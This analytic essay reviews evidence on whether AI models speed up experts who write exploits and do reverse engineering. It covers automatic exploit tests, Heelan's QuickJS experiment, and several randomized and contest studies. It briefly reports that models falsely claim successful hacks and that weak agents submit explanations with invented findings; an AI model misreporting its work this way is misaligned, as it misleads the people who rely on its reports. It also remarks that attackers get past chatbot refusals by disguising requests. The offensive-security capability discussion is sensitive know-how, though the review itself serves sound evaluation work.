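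In ExploitBench, the test took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and no human or AI had to judge the outcome. Its repeated runs also rejected all 429 submitted attempts that contained a fixed value which would be wrong the next time the program ran. A person reading the code might have missed some of these. Such strictness matters because models' own claims of success are unreliable. In a conference talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarized, Brumley reported that models readily claim to have hacked something without demonstrating it.

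Developers have automatic tests too, but code can pass them and still be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier research by Stroebl and colleagues on having a model keep writing programs until one passes. Wrong programs that pass the tests limit how accurate this method can be, and the best number of attempts is often small. A good exploit test has far fewer false passes, so its user can benefit from many more attempts.

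Even a good test may not show why an exploit worked. In ExploitGym, agents proved success by retrieving a hidden string. Mythos Preview did so for 226 flaws, but only 157 of its exploits used the intended flaw. Other AI systems had to read the agents' work to tell which ones did. Many attackers wouldn't care which flaw they used if it gave them the same control. But it would matter to someone who needed an exploit for a particular flaw, perhaps because the software's makers had already fixed the other one.

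Time saved on checks is probably only a small part of the advantage of having an automatic test. By a rough calculation, removing all the time METR's developers spent reviewing AI output, cleaning it up and waiting for it would lower the time ratio from 1.19 to about 1.04, which is still a slowdown. The larger part is that an expert can leave the AI to fail many times unattended.

### A break-even model

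A simple model shows how much this could matter. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let $T$ be the time an expert needs without AI, $h$ the human time spent on an AI attempt, including setting it up and checking it, and $p$ the chance that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the expert does the job by hand. The expected time is then

$$h + (1 - p)\,T$$

This is less than $T$ only if $p > h/T$, that is, if the chance of success is greater than the share of the job's normal time that the expert spends on the attempt.

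Suppose the job takes 120 minutes by hand and AI succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the expert spends 45 minutes instructing the AI and reading what it produces, the expected time is 45 + 0.7 × 120 = 129 minutes, so AI makes the expert slower. AI would have to succeed 37.5 percent of the time to break even. If an automatic test cuts the 45 minutes to 10, the expected time is 94 minutes, and AI would be worth trying even with a success rate of 9 percent.

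Now suppose the expert starts five attempts that run by themselves, and the human time is still 10 minutes in total. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, and the expected time is about 30 minutes.

| How the expert uses AI | Expected time (minutes) | Speed multiple |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 120 | 1 |
| One attempt, 45 minutes of human time | 129 | 0.93 |
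| One attempt, 10 minutes of human time | 94 | 1.28 |
| Up to five attempts, 45 minutes of human time for each | 145 | 0.83 |
| Five independent automatic attempts, 10 minutes of human time in total | 30 | 4.0 |

The AI succeeds 30 percent of the time in all these cases, whether it slows the expert down or makes them four times as fast. Retrying makes the expert even slower if they have to read every attempt, and much faster if they don't. A developer trial could therefore measure a slowdown accurately and still be weak evidence of how much the same AI would help an expert with a better test.

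Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used the same kind of formula in *GDPval* to estimate how AI might speed up other professional work. They collected tasks from 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks used for the estimate, experts needed 404 minutes on average, and another expert needed 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt. AI therefore has to produce acceptable work about 27 percent of the time to break even, ignoring the few minutes it spends working. GPT-4o's work beat the human expert's 12.5 percent of the time, which gives a speed multiple of 0.87. For the later o4-mini the figures were 29.1 percent and 1.02, and for GPT-5 they were 39 percent and 1.12. Letting the expert retry until the AI succeeded lowered GPT-4o's multiple to 0.46 and raised GPT-5's to 1.39. These multiples are calculated, since nobody timed people working this way. They also assume that an expert would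 redo rejected work from scratch, which may understate the speedup because fixing the work may be quicker.

Checking also limits how much even a perfect AI could speed up the work. Lijo points out that however accurate the AI is, the assisted time can't fall below the time spent instructing it, waiting for it and checking its work. In Patwardhan and colleagues' setup, that caps GPT-5's speed multiple at 3.6. In the invented example, the cap is 2.7 if the human time is 45 minutes and 12 if it is 10 minutes. Better models can't raise the cap unless they also reduce the human time, for example by producing work that is easier to check.

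The model leaves out several tasks that take time, such as building the test and a safe copy of the target to run it on. If that setup takes an hour, the expected time with a single automatic attempt rises from 94 minutes to 154, and the attempt is no longer worth making. Five independent attempts are still worth making, with an expected time of 90 minutes including setup. An expert who works on the same program for months does the setup only once, so AI's unattended attempts may help such specialists most, even though its explanations help them least.

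Automatic attempts can also need supervision. In Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit*, a member of a security firm describes having to notice when the AI was stuck, stop unproductive sessions and point it at better targets. The author did none of the technical work but still found the supervision exhausting. This is one person's account of one project, but it suggests that 10 minutes may be too low for a difficult target, even when the test needs no human.

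Finally, the model assumes that the job takes 120 minutes by hand whether or not the AI has failed. But the AI probably fails more often on difficult flaws, which also take the expert longer. Suppose it always succeeds on the easiest 30 percent of jobs, which would take an hour each by hand, and never on the others. If the average job still takes 120 minutes by hand, the expected time with a single attempt that takes 10 minutes of human time rises from 94 minutes to 112.

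### When attempts fail for the same reason

The 30-minute figure is right only if the attempts are independent, and they usually aren't. If the AI misunderstands how a program manages its memory, it may make the same mistake in all five attempts. And if a flaw can't be exploited at all, more attempts won't help. ExploitGym may contain flaws like that, because the researchers didn't have a working exploit for every one.

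Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that the usual formula for at least one success in $n$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$, is an upper limit when some problems are harder than others. The expected time should instead use the chance of failing every attempt, averaged over all the problems:

$$h + T \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^n\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the chance of success on a particular flaw, and it averages $p$ across flaws. Retrying helps little when $\theta$ is near 1, because the first attempt usually succeeds, or near 0, because nearly every attempt fails. The correlation, a number between 0 and 1, describes how strongly success on one attempt predicts success on another attempt at the same flaw. The next table applies this to the five automatic attempts, using the beta distribution (a standard family of curves) to describe how $\theta$ varies.

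| Correlation between attempts | Chance that all five fail | Expected time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 17% | 30 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 46 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 66 |
| 1 (all succeed or all fail) | 70% | 94 |

In the last row, the four extra attempts achieve nothing. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a quicker rule, which it calls crude. It counts $k$ attempts with correlation $\rho$ as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five attempts count as about 1.7, which gives an expected time of 76 minutes. According to Bay and Yearick's analysis, this differs from the table's 66 minutes because the rule is exact for how precisely repeated attempts measure an average success rate, but not for the chance that at least one of them works.

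Results on real exploits suggest that tries at the same flaw are substantially correlated. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview had three tries at each of the 41 flaws. It gained full control on 18 of them, with a median of two successes in three tries on those 18. If it averaged about two, it succeeded in roughly 36 of 123 tries, or 29 percent, close to the invented 30 percent. Independent tries with that success rate would have produced at least one success on about 26 flaws, usually only one per flaw. The actual successes were concentrated on fewer flaws, so a fourth or fifth try at one of the other 23 would probably have helped less than the simple formula implies.

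Using a different model for some attempts helps, but the gain is limited because models often exploit the same flaws. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. They had 91 of these in common, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Together they exploited 186 flaws, 29 more than Mythos Preview alone.

Research on ordinary programming shows the same pattern. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on 280 chains of requests, where each request builds on earlier work. When two different models both failed in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45 percent of the time, compared with the 5 percent expected if the positions were independent. *SWE-Trail* (2026) examined a set of bugs that coding agents attempted five times each. Failed attempts often tried to repair the same places in the code, though they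 didn't repeat the same steps. An expert who glances at why the first attempts failed and suggests a different approach could therefore do better than one who just runs more attempts. This raises $h$, but the extra minutes may be worthwhile.

### Heelan's experiment

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan described an experiment in which AI agents worked with an automatic test, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. One of his agents had found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He asked other agents, based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to write exploits for the flaw in six scenarios with different defences and different goals for the exploit.

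Heelan ran each agent ten times per task, with a limit that came to about $30 per run for Opus 4.5. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most successes took less than an hour. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest scenario in just over three hours for about $50, or closer to $150 counting the other attempts running in parallel.

Heelan's test ran each exploit and checked for an effect that QuickJS can't normally produce, so no human had to read the attempts. He thinks a task is ready for what he calls industrialisation when agents can search for a solution without human help and verify it quickly and accurately, and he considers exploit writing the ideal case. As the tasks got harder, using more computing kept producing solutions, and he reached the limit of his budget before he reached the limit of the models' ability. He concludes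 that attackers should soon be limited by how much AI computing they can pay for rather than by how many hackers they employ.

That conclusion fits the break-even model. Once human time per attempt is close to zero, the number of attempts depends on money. But Heelan had no human expert write the same exploits for comparison, so his experiment doesn't give a time ratio or a speed multiple. The 40 exploits are also weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be, because they all use the same flaw in one program, and that flaw may have been unusually convenient.

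Heelan gives two caveats. First, QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex, so success on it makes success on browsers likely but doesn't prove it. Second, the agents used known gaps in the defences rather than finding new, general ways to defeat them, though he notes that human exploit writers normally do the same.

Later results partly answer the first caveat. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws in V8, Chrome's own JavaScript engine, with its defences on. Unlike Heelan's agents, those in ExploitBench could see how V8's developers had fixed each flaw. The average run cost $204. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a complete series of exploits for Chrome in a test that used about 2.1 billion tokens, compared with 50 million for Heelan's hardest task.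 Larger targets seem to have taken more tokens to exploit, but the models could still exploit them, which is roughly what Heelan's conclusion predicts.

### Searching for flaws and attacking live targets

The argument from automatic checking is weaker for the search for flaws that comes before writing an exploit. An agent that reports no flaws may have missed one, and no test can confirm that the program is safe. A reported flaw may also be a false alarm. According to AI Engineer's summary of his talk, Brumley thinks anyone designing a system to find flaws must first develop a correct test for the ones it reports.

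False alarms are the easier part of this problem. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that looks for flaws in source code, then builds a disposable copy of the program and tries to exploit each candidate. Its developers report far fewer false alarms as a result. Some agents in ExploitGym also found and exploited flaws that nobody had told them about, and retrieving the hidden string proved that those flaws were real. So a search can have a ready test for success, but an expert still has to decide when to give up. The break-even model doesn't help with that decision, because it assumes that the job has a known length and that the expert eventually succeeds.

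Heelan thinks spending more on computing already helps agents find bugs. He cites OpenAI's Aardvark project, which reported finding more and better bugs as it used more computing. If he is right, the lack of a test for whether an agent has missed bugs may matter less to attackers than to defenders, because an attacker needs only one bug and can ignore the ones the agent missed.

Live targets are a harder case, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. The model can include this as an extra cost, $c$, that the expert pays whenever the AI fails. AI then saves time only if

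$$p > \frac{h + c}{T + c}$$

With $T$ at 120 minutes and $h$ at 10, AI was worth trying if it succeeded 9 percent of the time. If the expert needs eight hours to regain the same position after each failure, AI has to succeed 82 percent of the time. This assumes that the expert working alone never fails, so the real threshold would be lower. Planning five attempts doesn't help if the first failure prevents the rest.

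Attackers can avoid much of this slowdown by developing an exploit on their own copy of the target and using it only once it works. Their advantage then depends on how closely the copy matches the real system, including its version, settings and defences. Heelan argues that other parts of an attack can't be rehearsed this way. Moving through a victim's network, staying there and getting data out all require some searching inside the real system, where one wrong action can end the operation. He says his experiment is less informative about these tasks.

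He suggests judging progress on them indirectly, by watching whether companies can automate the work of the engineers who keep their online services running. These engineers face similar risks, since they can't undo a mistake like deleting the main database. If companies succeed in selling agents that do this work with general-purpose models, he expects the same models to be able to do much of an intruder's work too. In January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated the engineers' work.

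## What have experiments with security specialists found?

No published trial appears to compare professional exploit developers working with and without AI. Most hacking experiments study beginners. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, for example, 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple attacks, and those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Two experiments did include a group of security specialists. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) had people break into practice machines.

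### Reverse engineering with and without AI

Basque and colleagues recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. The experts had six years of experience on average and the novices two. Each participant worked on two small compiled programs and could use AI on one of them, chosen at random. The sessions lasted 109 hours in total.

Participants had to work out how somebody could read a protected file, and then explain it in writing. Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8, giving points for details such as recognizing an encryption method. Experts averaged 4.79 points and novices 3.12. (The paper describes these as scores without AI, but they match its averages for all sessions.)

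The AI was an add-on to IDA Pro, a standard tool for reading compiled code. It could summarize a function (a self-contained piece of a program), suggest names, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions in a chat window. The default model was GPT-4o, but participants could choose others of that generation, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the developers in METR's trial used in early 2025.

The main measure was how much people understood per minute:

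$$\text{understanding rate} = \frac{\text{score out of 8}}{\text{minutes spent}}$$

Novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 with AI, an increase of about 98 percent before rounding. At that rate, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between novices and experts. The experts' rate did not change significantly with AI, and Basque and colleagues describe the experts' average gain as marginal.

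This measure can reward quitting early, because participants decided when to stop. Someone who quits after ten minutes with 2 points scores 0.2 points per minute, which beats someone who explains everything in an hour (0.13). Participants also received the same $50 gift card whether or not their answers were right. Part of the novices' gain could therefore come from stopping sooner, which would help an attacker less than understanding more.

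AI seems to have changed where the experts spent their time. Experts with AI were much faster on four functions that contained well-known algorithms, such as a common way of encoding data. The gain was up to 2.4 times according to the paper's abstract, but at least 248 percent according to a later passage. On two functions written specially for the experiment, experts with AI took far longer than those without it. The researchers conclude that experts relied on the AI for routine recognition and spent the time they saved on the unusual parts.

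That reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Only about a dozen experts worked on each program with AI and about a dozen without. The six functions are also the ones, out of roughly fifty, where the difference was statistically significant. Picking out the significant results from small samples tends to exaggerate the size of the difference.

AI also sometimes misled people about vulnerabilities. Three participants described a flaw that did not exist because the AI had suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. People who used the vulnerability-finding feature more had lower scores, though people who were already struggling may have used it more. Overall, the number of explanations containing a mistake was the same with and without AI, at ten each.

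The experts also ended up with more labels and comments in their files when they used AI, 84 on average instead of 54. People who wrote more labels themselves tended to understand more, but the labels that the AI added had no detectable relationship with understanding. This resembles the developer studies in which AI multiplied lines of code but not releases. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a theory of what the code does, and that accepting the AI's name lets the analyst skip that step.

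### What the practitioners thought

Before the experiment, Basque and colleagues surveyed 153 people who had used AI for reverse engineering, including the 48 participants. About 25 percent considered it highly advantageous, 68 percent occasionally beneficial and 7 percent unhelpful. These answers are more favourable than the experts' results but don't contradict them, because a tool can help occasionally and still save no time overall if its mistakes take up the time it saves elsewhere. The survey left out anyone who had never tried AI, and 43 percent of respondents were students.

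After the experiment, experts still rated some features as more useful than the data suggested. They judged others more realistically, rating summaries as helpful and vulnerability reports as unhelpful, in line with the measurements. One called the AI "a hit or miss on usefulness" but found its summaries easy to check.

METR's developers were almost as optimistic about AI after using it as they had been before. At the university contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, where most players were undergraduates, people expected less from AI after using it. Their trust in its output also fell, especially among those who knew more about hacking. This difference may be because a hacking challenge gives quick, clear feedback. Players who follow bad advice don't get the hidden string, while a developer may still finish the task without noticing the lost time.

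### What "no significant change" leaves open

"No significant change" means that the experiment could not distinguish the experts' gain from zero. With only 24 experts, it could easily have missed a real gain.

Basque and colleagues give no confidence interval for the experts, but their other figures allow a rough one. Among everyone using AI, the ten best performers averaged 0.17 points per minute, the ten worst 0.02, and the whole group 0.08. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 or more. If the experts varied by the same amount, the standard error of a comparison between 24 sessions with AI and 24 without it would be

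$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{24} + \tfrac{1}{24}} \approx 0.014$$

A 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 0.03 in each direction, a little over a third of the experts' average rate of 0.08. So if the experts had done equally well with and without AI, the interval would have run from about 0.64 to 1.36 times their normal rate. That range includes both the slowdown in METR's first trial (0.84) and the speedup among Google's engineers (1.27). AI would have had to raise the experts' rate by about half for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain.

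This calculation is approximate. Experts probably varied somewhat less than the whole group, since nine of the ten worst performers were novices. Comparing each expert's two sessions, instead of treating them as the work of different people, might also have given a more precise result.

The novices' gain was statistically significant and the experts' wasn't, but that doesn't establish that AI helped novices more. Even if the experts gained nothing, the gap between the two effects would be less than two standard errors on the same assumptions. The experiment provides decent evidence that AI helped novices, but little evidence about how much it helped experts.

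### What the experiment did not test

The experiment covered only the first stage of exploit writing, understanding the program, and made that stage harder than usual. Participants could read the program but not run it or use a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. An expert would normally check the AI's claims by running the program. The three people who pursued a flaw that didn't exist might have realized this much sooner if they could have tested it.

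Participants had to describe how an exploit would work but did not have to write one, so the experiment did not cover the stages where automatic tests could help most. The programs were also small, at under 500 lines each, and contained none of the obfuscation that some software makers use to hinder reverse engineering.

The experts in Basque and colleagues' experiment worked on two unfamiliar programs and showed no clear gain from AI. This is weak evidence against the inference that AI helps experts more on unfamiliar programs, because the two programs were in compiled form, where AI may help less, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate speedup.

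### Professional hackers at Meta

Wan and colleagues tested people on something closer to an attack. They recruited 62 Meta employees. Half had offensive security experience, for example as penetration testers (people whom organizations pay to break into their systems). The other 31 had technical backgrounds but were not security experts.

Each person had an hour to take over a practice machine using a search engine, then another hour to take over a different machine using both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. The researchers divided the work into four phases, from finding the machine on the network to gaining full control of it. Both machines were rated easy, and neither required participants to develop a new exploit.

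Experts completed 6 percent fewer phases with AI, and novices completed 22 percent more. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.75 for experts and 0.34 for novices). No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

The researchers randomized which machine came first, but the hour with AI always came second, so this was not a randomized trial of AI. That order could have made AI look better, if participants used what they learned in the first hour, or worse, if they were tired or late for a meeting. One participant reported losing time by letting the model finish long answers for the observers' benefit.

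Wan and colleagues call the uplift negligible in one place, but they state more accurately in their limitations that the study could have detected only large effects. Their result makes it unlikely that a 2024 chatbot transformed what these professionals could do in an hour, but it doesn't rule out a useful speedup or a slowdown.

Only 12 of the 31 experts said the AI had helped them quite a bit or a lot, while 14 said it had helped very little or not at all. Across all participants, how much people felt they had benefited was almost unrelated to how much faster they had been (the strongest correlation was 0.19).

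### When a study times only those who finish

Wan and colleagues also compared times for phases that the same person had completed in both hours. The experts finished these phases an average of 1 minute and 44 seconds faster with AI, even though they got less done with it overall. Both differences may be noise, but they illustrate a problem that affects several hacking studies.

Suppose four people attempt a challenge with an eight-hour limit. Without AI they would need 2, 4, 6 and 10 hours, so the fourth would run out of time. The table shows two invented effects of AI. In the first, AI cuts everyone's time by a quarter. In the second, it adds three hours to the third person's time and doesn't affect the others.

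| | No AI | AI saves everyone a quarter | AI only delays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| B | 4 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| C | 6 hours | 4.5 hours | Would need 9, doesn't finish |
| D | Would need 10, doesn't finish | 7.5 hours | Would need 10, doesn't finish |
| Average among finishers | 4 hours | 4.1 hours | 3 hours |
| Average, counting non-finishers as 8 hours | 5 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.5 hours |

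In the first case, AI makes everyone 1.33 times as fast, but the finishers' average gets slightly worse because a slow person has joined them. In the second case, AI helps nobody, but the finishers look 1.33 times as fast because a slow person has dropped out. Randomly assigning people to AI doesn't prevent either error, because it makes the two groups comparable at the start but not necessarily the people who finish.

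Counting non-finishers as having used the full eight hours gives the right direction in both cases, but understates the gain in the first. Wan and colleagues' main test uses a similar method, survival analysis, which compares the share of people still working on a phase in the two conditions at each moment, and so includes people who never finish. This test produced the p-values of 0.75 and 0.34, and it deserves more weight than the figure of 1 minute and 44 seconds.

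### RAND's trial of people below expert level

The same problem complicates the speedups in RAND's trial for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. None was an expert, but the researchers distinguished novices from "technical" participants, who had more relevant skills. The challenges included three complete attacks, each a chain of steps.

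AI's effects on whether participants completed a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These figures were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because AI may have changed who finished, particularly among novices. The 2.2 figure is too low if AI helped slower novices finish, and too high if it discouraged some slow novices who would otherwise have finished. The gap between 2.2 and 1.4 is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between skill levels than it appears.

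The 1.4 figure comes from the more skilled group in a randomized trial of hacking, but even that group was below expert level, so the figure may not carry over to experts. Novices in the trial gained most on the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started, and experts don't need that help because they already know how to start.

Refusals may have reduced the measured effects. Half of the participants with AI had a model decline to answer at some point, and 40 percent of those, or about a fifth of the AI group, needed at least three more attempts to get help. Players at the university contest also complained about refusals, and several called them the most frustrating part of using AI.

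The RAND trial measured how much AI helps people who have to deal with its safeguards. That is the right measure for a public chatbot, but it could underestimate how much AI helps attackers who use a model without safeguards or who are better at making their requests look legitimate. Refusals can't explain the results at Meta, because Wan and colleagues gave participants an unmoderated version of the model.

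### Hack The Box's elite teams

The largest claimed gain for skilled hackers comes from the *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026 by Hack The Box, which sells security training and ran the NeuroGrid contest in November 2025. The report compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Among all teams that solved a challenge, those with AI were 1.4 times as fast. Among the top 5 percent, those with AI were 4.1 times as fast and solved 1.69 times as large a share of the challenges.

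Teams chose whether to enter with AI, although Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison. The figure for elite teams may also rest on a small sample. If the company took the top 5 percent of each group, it compared about six AI teams with about 48 human-only teams. It also defined "elite" by how well teams did in the contest, not by their skill beforehand. A team of average hackers with an excellent agent could therefore count as elite, and its speed would look like a benefit of AI to top hackers.

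Ranking by results could also produce the pattern the company reports, in which the speed advantage of AI grows with skill. Teams that solve challenges quickly have time to solve more of them, so a group with a wide range of speeds will have very fast teams at the top and slow ones at the bottom. Consistent with this, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that weaker teams with AI were 12.5 percent slower than comparable teams without it. The company attributes this to inexperienced users getting stuck in unproductive loops, which may also be true.

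The speed figures cover only the teams that solved each challenge, so they have the same problem as RAND's. IT Brief New Zealand made the 4.1 sound even bigger by describing it as an increase in elite teams' output, when it is a difference in median solving time. The corresponding figure for challenges solved is 1.69. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

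Hack The Box's later publication, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, is more cautious. In the 2026 contest it covers, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent, but it says this association does not prove that the agents caused the better results. NeuroGrid's results don't prove causation either, so although a fourfold speedup for top hackers is possible, NeuroGrid is weak evidence for it.

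### Trials of defenders

Specialists who defend systems have taken part in proper randomized trials, and those trials found clear gains. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, report that AI improved both speed and accuracy on tasks such as summarizing an incident and analyzing a script. In a trial with experienced professionals, Microsoft found that they were 14 to 39 percent faster, depending on the task. (The top figure is a speed multiple of 1.64 if it refers to time saved and 1.39 if it refers to the rate of work.)

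In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent that helps analysts sort emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute as those without it. Part of that gain came from the agent moving the emails most likely to be phishing to the front of the queue, so analysts didn't necessarily judge each email 6.5 times as fast.

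All three studies come from Microsoft, which sells the products. Their tasks involve a lot of reading and summarizing, which language models have been good at for years, and have little in common with writing exploits. But the studies show that people with experience in security can still benefit from AI.

### What AI companies measure instead

AI companies have the models, money and contacts to run a trial with exploit developers, and they already run human trials in another field. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, lists two human uplift trials, both in biology. On cyber risk, the companies' public summaries emphasize what a model can do by itself. Anthropic judged the later Mythos 5 by tests of skills such as exploit development, and its headline results for Mythos 5.1 include ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

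OpenAI also used expert assessments when it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. According to The Decoder, ten outside specialists at the security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview and called it "a major advance". Such judgements are useful for learning what a model can do, but nobody timed the same specialists working without it.

The difference between the two fields probably has a practical reason, though this is an inference. Biology trials need people to carry out the laboratory work, whereas a model can attack a test system directly. A company that has watched it succeed may see little need to recruit hackers as well. But testing the model alone doesn't show how much an expert gains by working with it.

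### Do experts gain less, or were the models too weak?

| Study | People | Result with AI | Did chance decide who used AI, or on what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque and colleagues | 24 expert reverse engineers | No significant change in understanding per minute | Yes |
| Wan and colleagues | 31 offensive security specialists | 6% fewer phases completed (not significant) | No |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Technical participants below expert level | 5 points more completions on the easiest attack, finishers 1.4 times as fast (not significant) | Yes |
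| Hack The Box | Top 5 percent of contest teams | 4.1 times as fast among solvers | No |
| Microsoft | Experienced defenders | 14 to 39% faster | Yes |
| METR's first trial | 16 experienced developers | 19% more time | Yes |

In each of the first three studies in the table, a less skilled group appeared to gain more. Each contrast is weak by itself, but the agreement among all three makes the pattern somewhat more credible. *ALT4Decompile* (2025), a much smaller study, hints at the same pattern. Its 12 participants rated AI-improved versions of compiled code. The least experienced benefited most, and the professionals gave lower ratings because they could already read the ordinary version.

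The results for experts also resemble METR's first trial more than the early studies that found large speedups. In both security and software development, AI may have mostly told experts things they already knew. It helped the experts in Basque and colleagues' study recognize standard algorithms, but that was a small part of the job. However, the evidence that experience reduces the benefit for developers is inconclusive, and Microsoft's defenders gained despite their experience. The results for experts are better described as "no large gain detected" than as "small gains", because neither of the two studies of offensive specialists could have measured a small gain.

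The experiments plausibly found no large gains because they used older models. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, while Mythos Preview succeeds on 73 percent of them. The models used by Basque and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues all predate April 2025. When Wan and colleagues let Llama 3 models attack a system by themselves, every attempt to exploit it failed. An expert could ask such an assistant for information but could not hand it the difficult part of the job. The developer results are consistent with this explanation, since METR's estimate for returning developers moved from a slowdown to a probable speedup within a year.

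But newer models alone were not enough. RAND's participants had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and still failed the harder attacks. Sperisen and colleagues later found that agents could complete those attacks with hardly any human help. The agents had a newer model, but they could also run commands and see the results, whereas RAND's participants were using chatbots. At the university contest, poor prompts often held players back more than the model's reasoning did. Players with more hacking expertise wrote better prompts, which suggests that experts could gain more than novices once a tool can act on detailed instructions. Only three of the 41 players rated as experts, so this is little more than a hypothesis.

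Neither group of offensive specialists had a tool that could act on its own. The experts in Basque and colleagues' study had an add-on that explained code, and those in Wan and colleagues' study had to copy text between a chat window and the machine they were attacking. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares human reverse engineers with agents, but no one has measured how much the same experts would gain from working with a current agent.

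## Do trials of AI assistance still apply when AI agents work alone?

A trial of an AI assistant measures how long a person takes to do a job with help. An agent can do the job while the person does something else, so the person only spends time instructing it, checking the result, and doing the work by hand if it fails. A time ratio from an assistance trial can then greatly understate how much of the person's time AI saves.

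The same model could slow an expert down or speed them up, depending on how they use it. Suppose a job takes an expert ten hours by hand. At the time ratio of 1.19 from METR's first trial, it would take 11.9 hours with AI. If the expert instead hands the whole job to an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time, they might spend half an hour instructing it and checking the result, then do the job by hand if it fails. The expected human time is half an hour plus a fifth of ten hours, or 2.5 hours, a speed multiple of 4.

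The difference is probably larger for longer jobs. Someone using an assistant works through the whole job, while instructing an agent may take little longer for a forty-hour job than for a four-hour one. METR's first trial kept tasks to about two hours, so it left out the jobs where handing the work to an agent could save the most time.

### Agents on tests that people have taken

RAND's hacking challenges show how quickly results about AI assistance can go out of date. Nearly all the human participants failed the harder challenges, but in a retest that Sperisen and colleagues published in June 2026, agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The agents ran on Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, and people stepped in only to work around hung processes. The human trial fairly measured what non-experts could do with the chatbots of August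 2025, but it would have been a very poor forecast of what the same people could get done with an agent eight months later.

One model used progress that a different model had already made on a target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an attack, but it also means at least one run may have had a head start. The retest doesn't give a speed multiple for experts either, because no experts attempted the challenges. An agent would save nearly a full day on a challenge that takes an expert a day, but very little time on one that takes twenty minutes.

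Reverse engineering offers a closer comparison with skilled people. In *Humans vs. Machines*, published in October 2026, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues tested nine models on the two programs from Basque and colleagues' experiment. One program exchanges messages using its own protocol, and the other is an encrypted file manager. Like the human participants, the agents could read the compiled programs in IDA Pro but not run them. Each model tried each program five times. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the written explanations and agreed with human markers 94.5 percent of the time in a sample of 200.

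| | Message program (out of 7) | File manager (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people on each program | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Remaining 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The researchers tested whether the data could rule out a model being more than one point worse than the ten best people. Of the nine models, only GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 met this standard on both programs. The ten best people were those who understood the most per minute among all 48 participants on each program. Half of the participants had an AI assistant for any given program, so some of the best human scores presumably came from people with AI help.

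The three successful models took about 11 minutes per program on average, while the best people took 75 minutes on one program and 47 on the other. That makes the agents 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast, but those figures don't measure how much faster an expert would be with an agent's help. The expert would spend almost none of the 11 minutes working, but would need some time afterwards to read the explanation and decide whether to believe it. That check matters because in most of the runs that scored zero, a weaker model barely looked at the program and then submitted a full explanation with invented claims.

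Basque and colleagues found no clear gain among experts, but for small programs like these, that result is now weak evidence of what AI can do for an expert, because an agent can reach a similar level of understanding by itself.

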